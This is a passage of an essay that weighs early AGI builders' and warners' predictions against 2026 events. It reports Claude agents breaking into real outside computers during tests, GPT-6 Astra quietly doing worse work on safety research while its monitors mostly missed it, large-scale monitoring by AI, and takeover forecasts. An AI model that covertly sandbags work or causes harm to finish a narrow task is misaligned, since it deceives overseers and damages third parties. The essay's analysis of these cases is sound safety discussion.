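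In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published the month before, Anthropic had blamed its own poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It said it had described both faults in its reports on earlier models. Anthropic had therefore learned what was wrong by studying early systems, as Goertzel hoped, but stronger models still had the same faults. Studying early machines, the second step of his plan, is useful only if somebody can then fix what they find, or is willing to stop until they can.

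Anthropic says it has fixed some of this. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* quotes the company as saying that many of the behaviours in the oldest case have changed considerably in later models. In that case, the model tried several times to abandon its task before it did any damage, but had no way to leave. It rarely considered that the machine it was attacking might belong to someone outside the exercise.

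The warning also came late. The oldest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the finished model on 5 February but discovered the incident only in August. By then companies had released four more models that set records on Epoch's index, including one from Anthropic. DeepMind's plan depends on testing one generation before the next arrives, but in this case several more arrived before anyone knew about the incident.

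Anthropic missed the January case at first because its search of about 141,000 test-run records left out a set of runs that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is somewhat reassuring. But the builders of the 2000s imagined people observing a young machine as parents watch a child, and at this scale another copy of the machine or a closely related model does most of the watching.

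In November OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported a fault that was harder to see, in which GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research on making AI more capable. The company's monitors mostly missed this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

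Someone who watched only a few tasks would have been very unlikely to notice such a gap. If the items were independent, a researcher would need about 490 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual level of statistical significance. OpenAI's staff noticed because they had seen the model give up on solutions that were working, and they then set up a proper comparison, which counts in favour of learning by experience.

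The previous model's result counts against the idea that gradual building gives enough warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, showed essentially no gap. Anyone who tested it for this fault would have found it trustworthy, but would have been wrong to expect the same of the stronger model that followed within months. Goertzel's plan to learn from artificial toddlers had the same weakness.

The case resembles silent failure in that the model's conduct looked acceptable to the systems monitoring it. But Yudkowsky's selfish AI hid a plan to take over, whereas GPT-6 Astra's poor work was associated with ethical doubts about its assigned tasks. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Still, companies now rely on AI to do much of their safety research, and an assistant that does it badly without saying so, whatever its reasons, weakens the part of Goertzel's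 plan on which the rest depends.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts much of this. In Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*, he describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says no lab has solved alignment and monitoring.

### Safe because it is weak

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because it judged that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good values. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

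Goertzel had relied on the same reason with Novamente and later with OmegaClaw. It was sound both times, and METR may well be right too. But Novamente was so far from dangerous that its makers could have been wrong by a factor of a thousand without hurting anyone. The models METR reviewed could already break into real organizations' computers, so a judgement that they are too weak to cause a catastrophe has to be much more exact.

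A developer who says the risk is low because its model is weak has to keep checking that claim, because every improvement to the model undermines it. At Epoch's trend rate, the best models gain more than a point a month. Once the model is no longer weak, the developer needs safeguards or well-taught values to keep the risk low, and METR did not find the evidence for those convincing. Goertzel had no such evidence either, but he had no machine capable enough to require it.

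### Who decided what to do next

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Few of the builders ever promised to pause a leading project for safety, and the announcement shows that a company under heavy competition can do so.

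The delay may have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. They want a pause across the whole industry, so they have some reason to stress how little one company can achieve alone. But a small figure is plausible, because other companies are still training models and Anthropic's own researchers can keep looking for improvements to put into the delayed model.

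OpenAI has also slowed down in places. According to Help Net Security, it paused some of its reinforcement-learning work after a security incident in July while it strengthened its testing and monitoring. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules compulsory. That same weekend the company described how much AI was speeding up its research, and it still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A person can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, and Goertzel's plan did not solve that problem.

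Hibbard predicted in 2003 that the public would demand regulation once machines began to show real intelligence. European Union law now includes some of the powers he wanted governments to have. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

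Hibbard's scheme was stricter because it put the burden of proof on the designers. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers companies' tests of unreleased models. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests. The Commission also had to wait more than five years for these powers after proposing the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right about 2027, a new law that took as long would come far too late.

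The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the closest humanity has come to a joint decision, but it is much weaker than the Act. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts to one another about serious incidents. Such alerts would be useful, because a fault in one company's models may well exist in another's. But the Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so the signatories have no agreed point at which to stop. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

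In 2026 governments, company heads and voters discussed the choice that Goertzel's plan had left to humanity, with far more evidence than anyone had in 2010. But no institution was able to make that choice and hold everyone to it.

### How the warners' predictions have fared

The Singularity Institute also made predictions, and several have turned out badly. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a lone hacker might one day build an AI, and the Institute planned to build its own. Both ideas assumed that success would depend on a clever program that a small team could write by hand and that would then improve its own code. Instead, large companies reached the frontier by training neural networks in enormous data centres. The median researcher at OpenAI now uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year. Hibbard's forecast of $5 billion computers owned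 by corporations was much closer.

A program that secretly rewrote itself in a basement would have given no warning, and nobody could have regulated it. But huge data centres are hard to hide, and large companies employ many people who may object, so inspection and treaties are more practical than the Institute thought. Yudkowsky later came to support government controls, which suggests that Hibbard was right about the need for enforcement, though not about what to enforce.

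Self-improvement has also taken a different form from the one the Institute described, in which an AI rewrites its own source code until it becomes a superintelligence. Instead, thousands of agents write code and run experiments for human researchers, who use the results to train a new model. This is slower than the process Yudkowsky described and gives people many chances to intervene. His central idea, that each improvement can make the next one easier to find, still applies to the company as a whole, and METR's estimate suggests that this effect has begun to matter.

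The Institute's remedy has done worst, because nobody has produced the provably safe design that it wanted builders to wait for. Current methods make such a design harder to imagine, since developers who can't fully explain what a trained network is doing can't prove what its goals are. Legg predicted in 2009 that the Institute would almost certainly fail, and he was right about that. Its failure doesn't show that it was wrong about the danger, or that a proof was unnecessary.

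Yudkowsky did better at predicting how machines would misbehave. Anthropic described one of its models' faults as a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task, which would also describe the traffic AI in his 2001 example that ran over pedestrians. Voss had reassured people that an AGI would have no agenda of its own, but the models did not need one to break into real computers; they did so because they were trying to finish an exercise.

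But Yudkowsky also argued that human motives would not appear in an AI's code on their own. That was reasonable for a program written by hand. However, some of what language models learn from human writing looks like human motivation, including the doubts that accompanied GPT-6 Astra's poor work. This gives developers something to build on that the Institute did not expect, but it also means that models may cut corners on jobs they disapprove of, as people do.

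The Institute's most important predictions, a hard takeoff and human extinction if nobody has solved the problem first, concern machines that don't exist yet. Years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence against them, and the incidents of 2026 are weak evidence for them. The AI Futures Project currently forecasts that AI will outperform the best human researchers in 2027. If that AI then takes several years to pull far ahead of everyone else, the Institute will have been wrong about speed, and Goertzel's kind of experiment will have had time to work.
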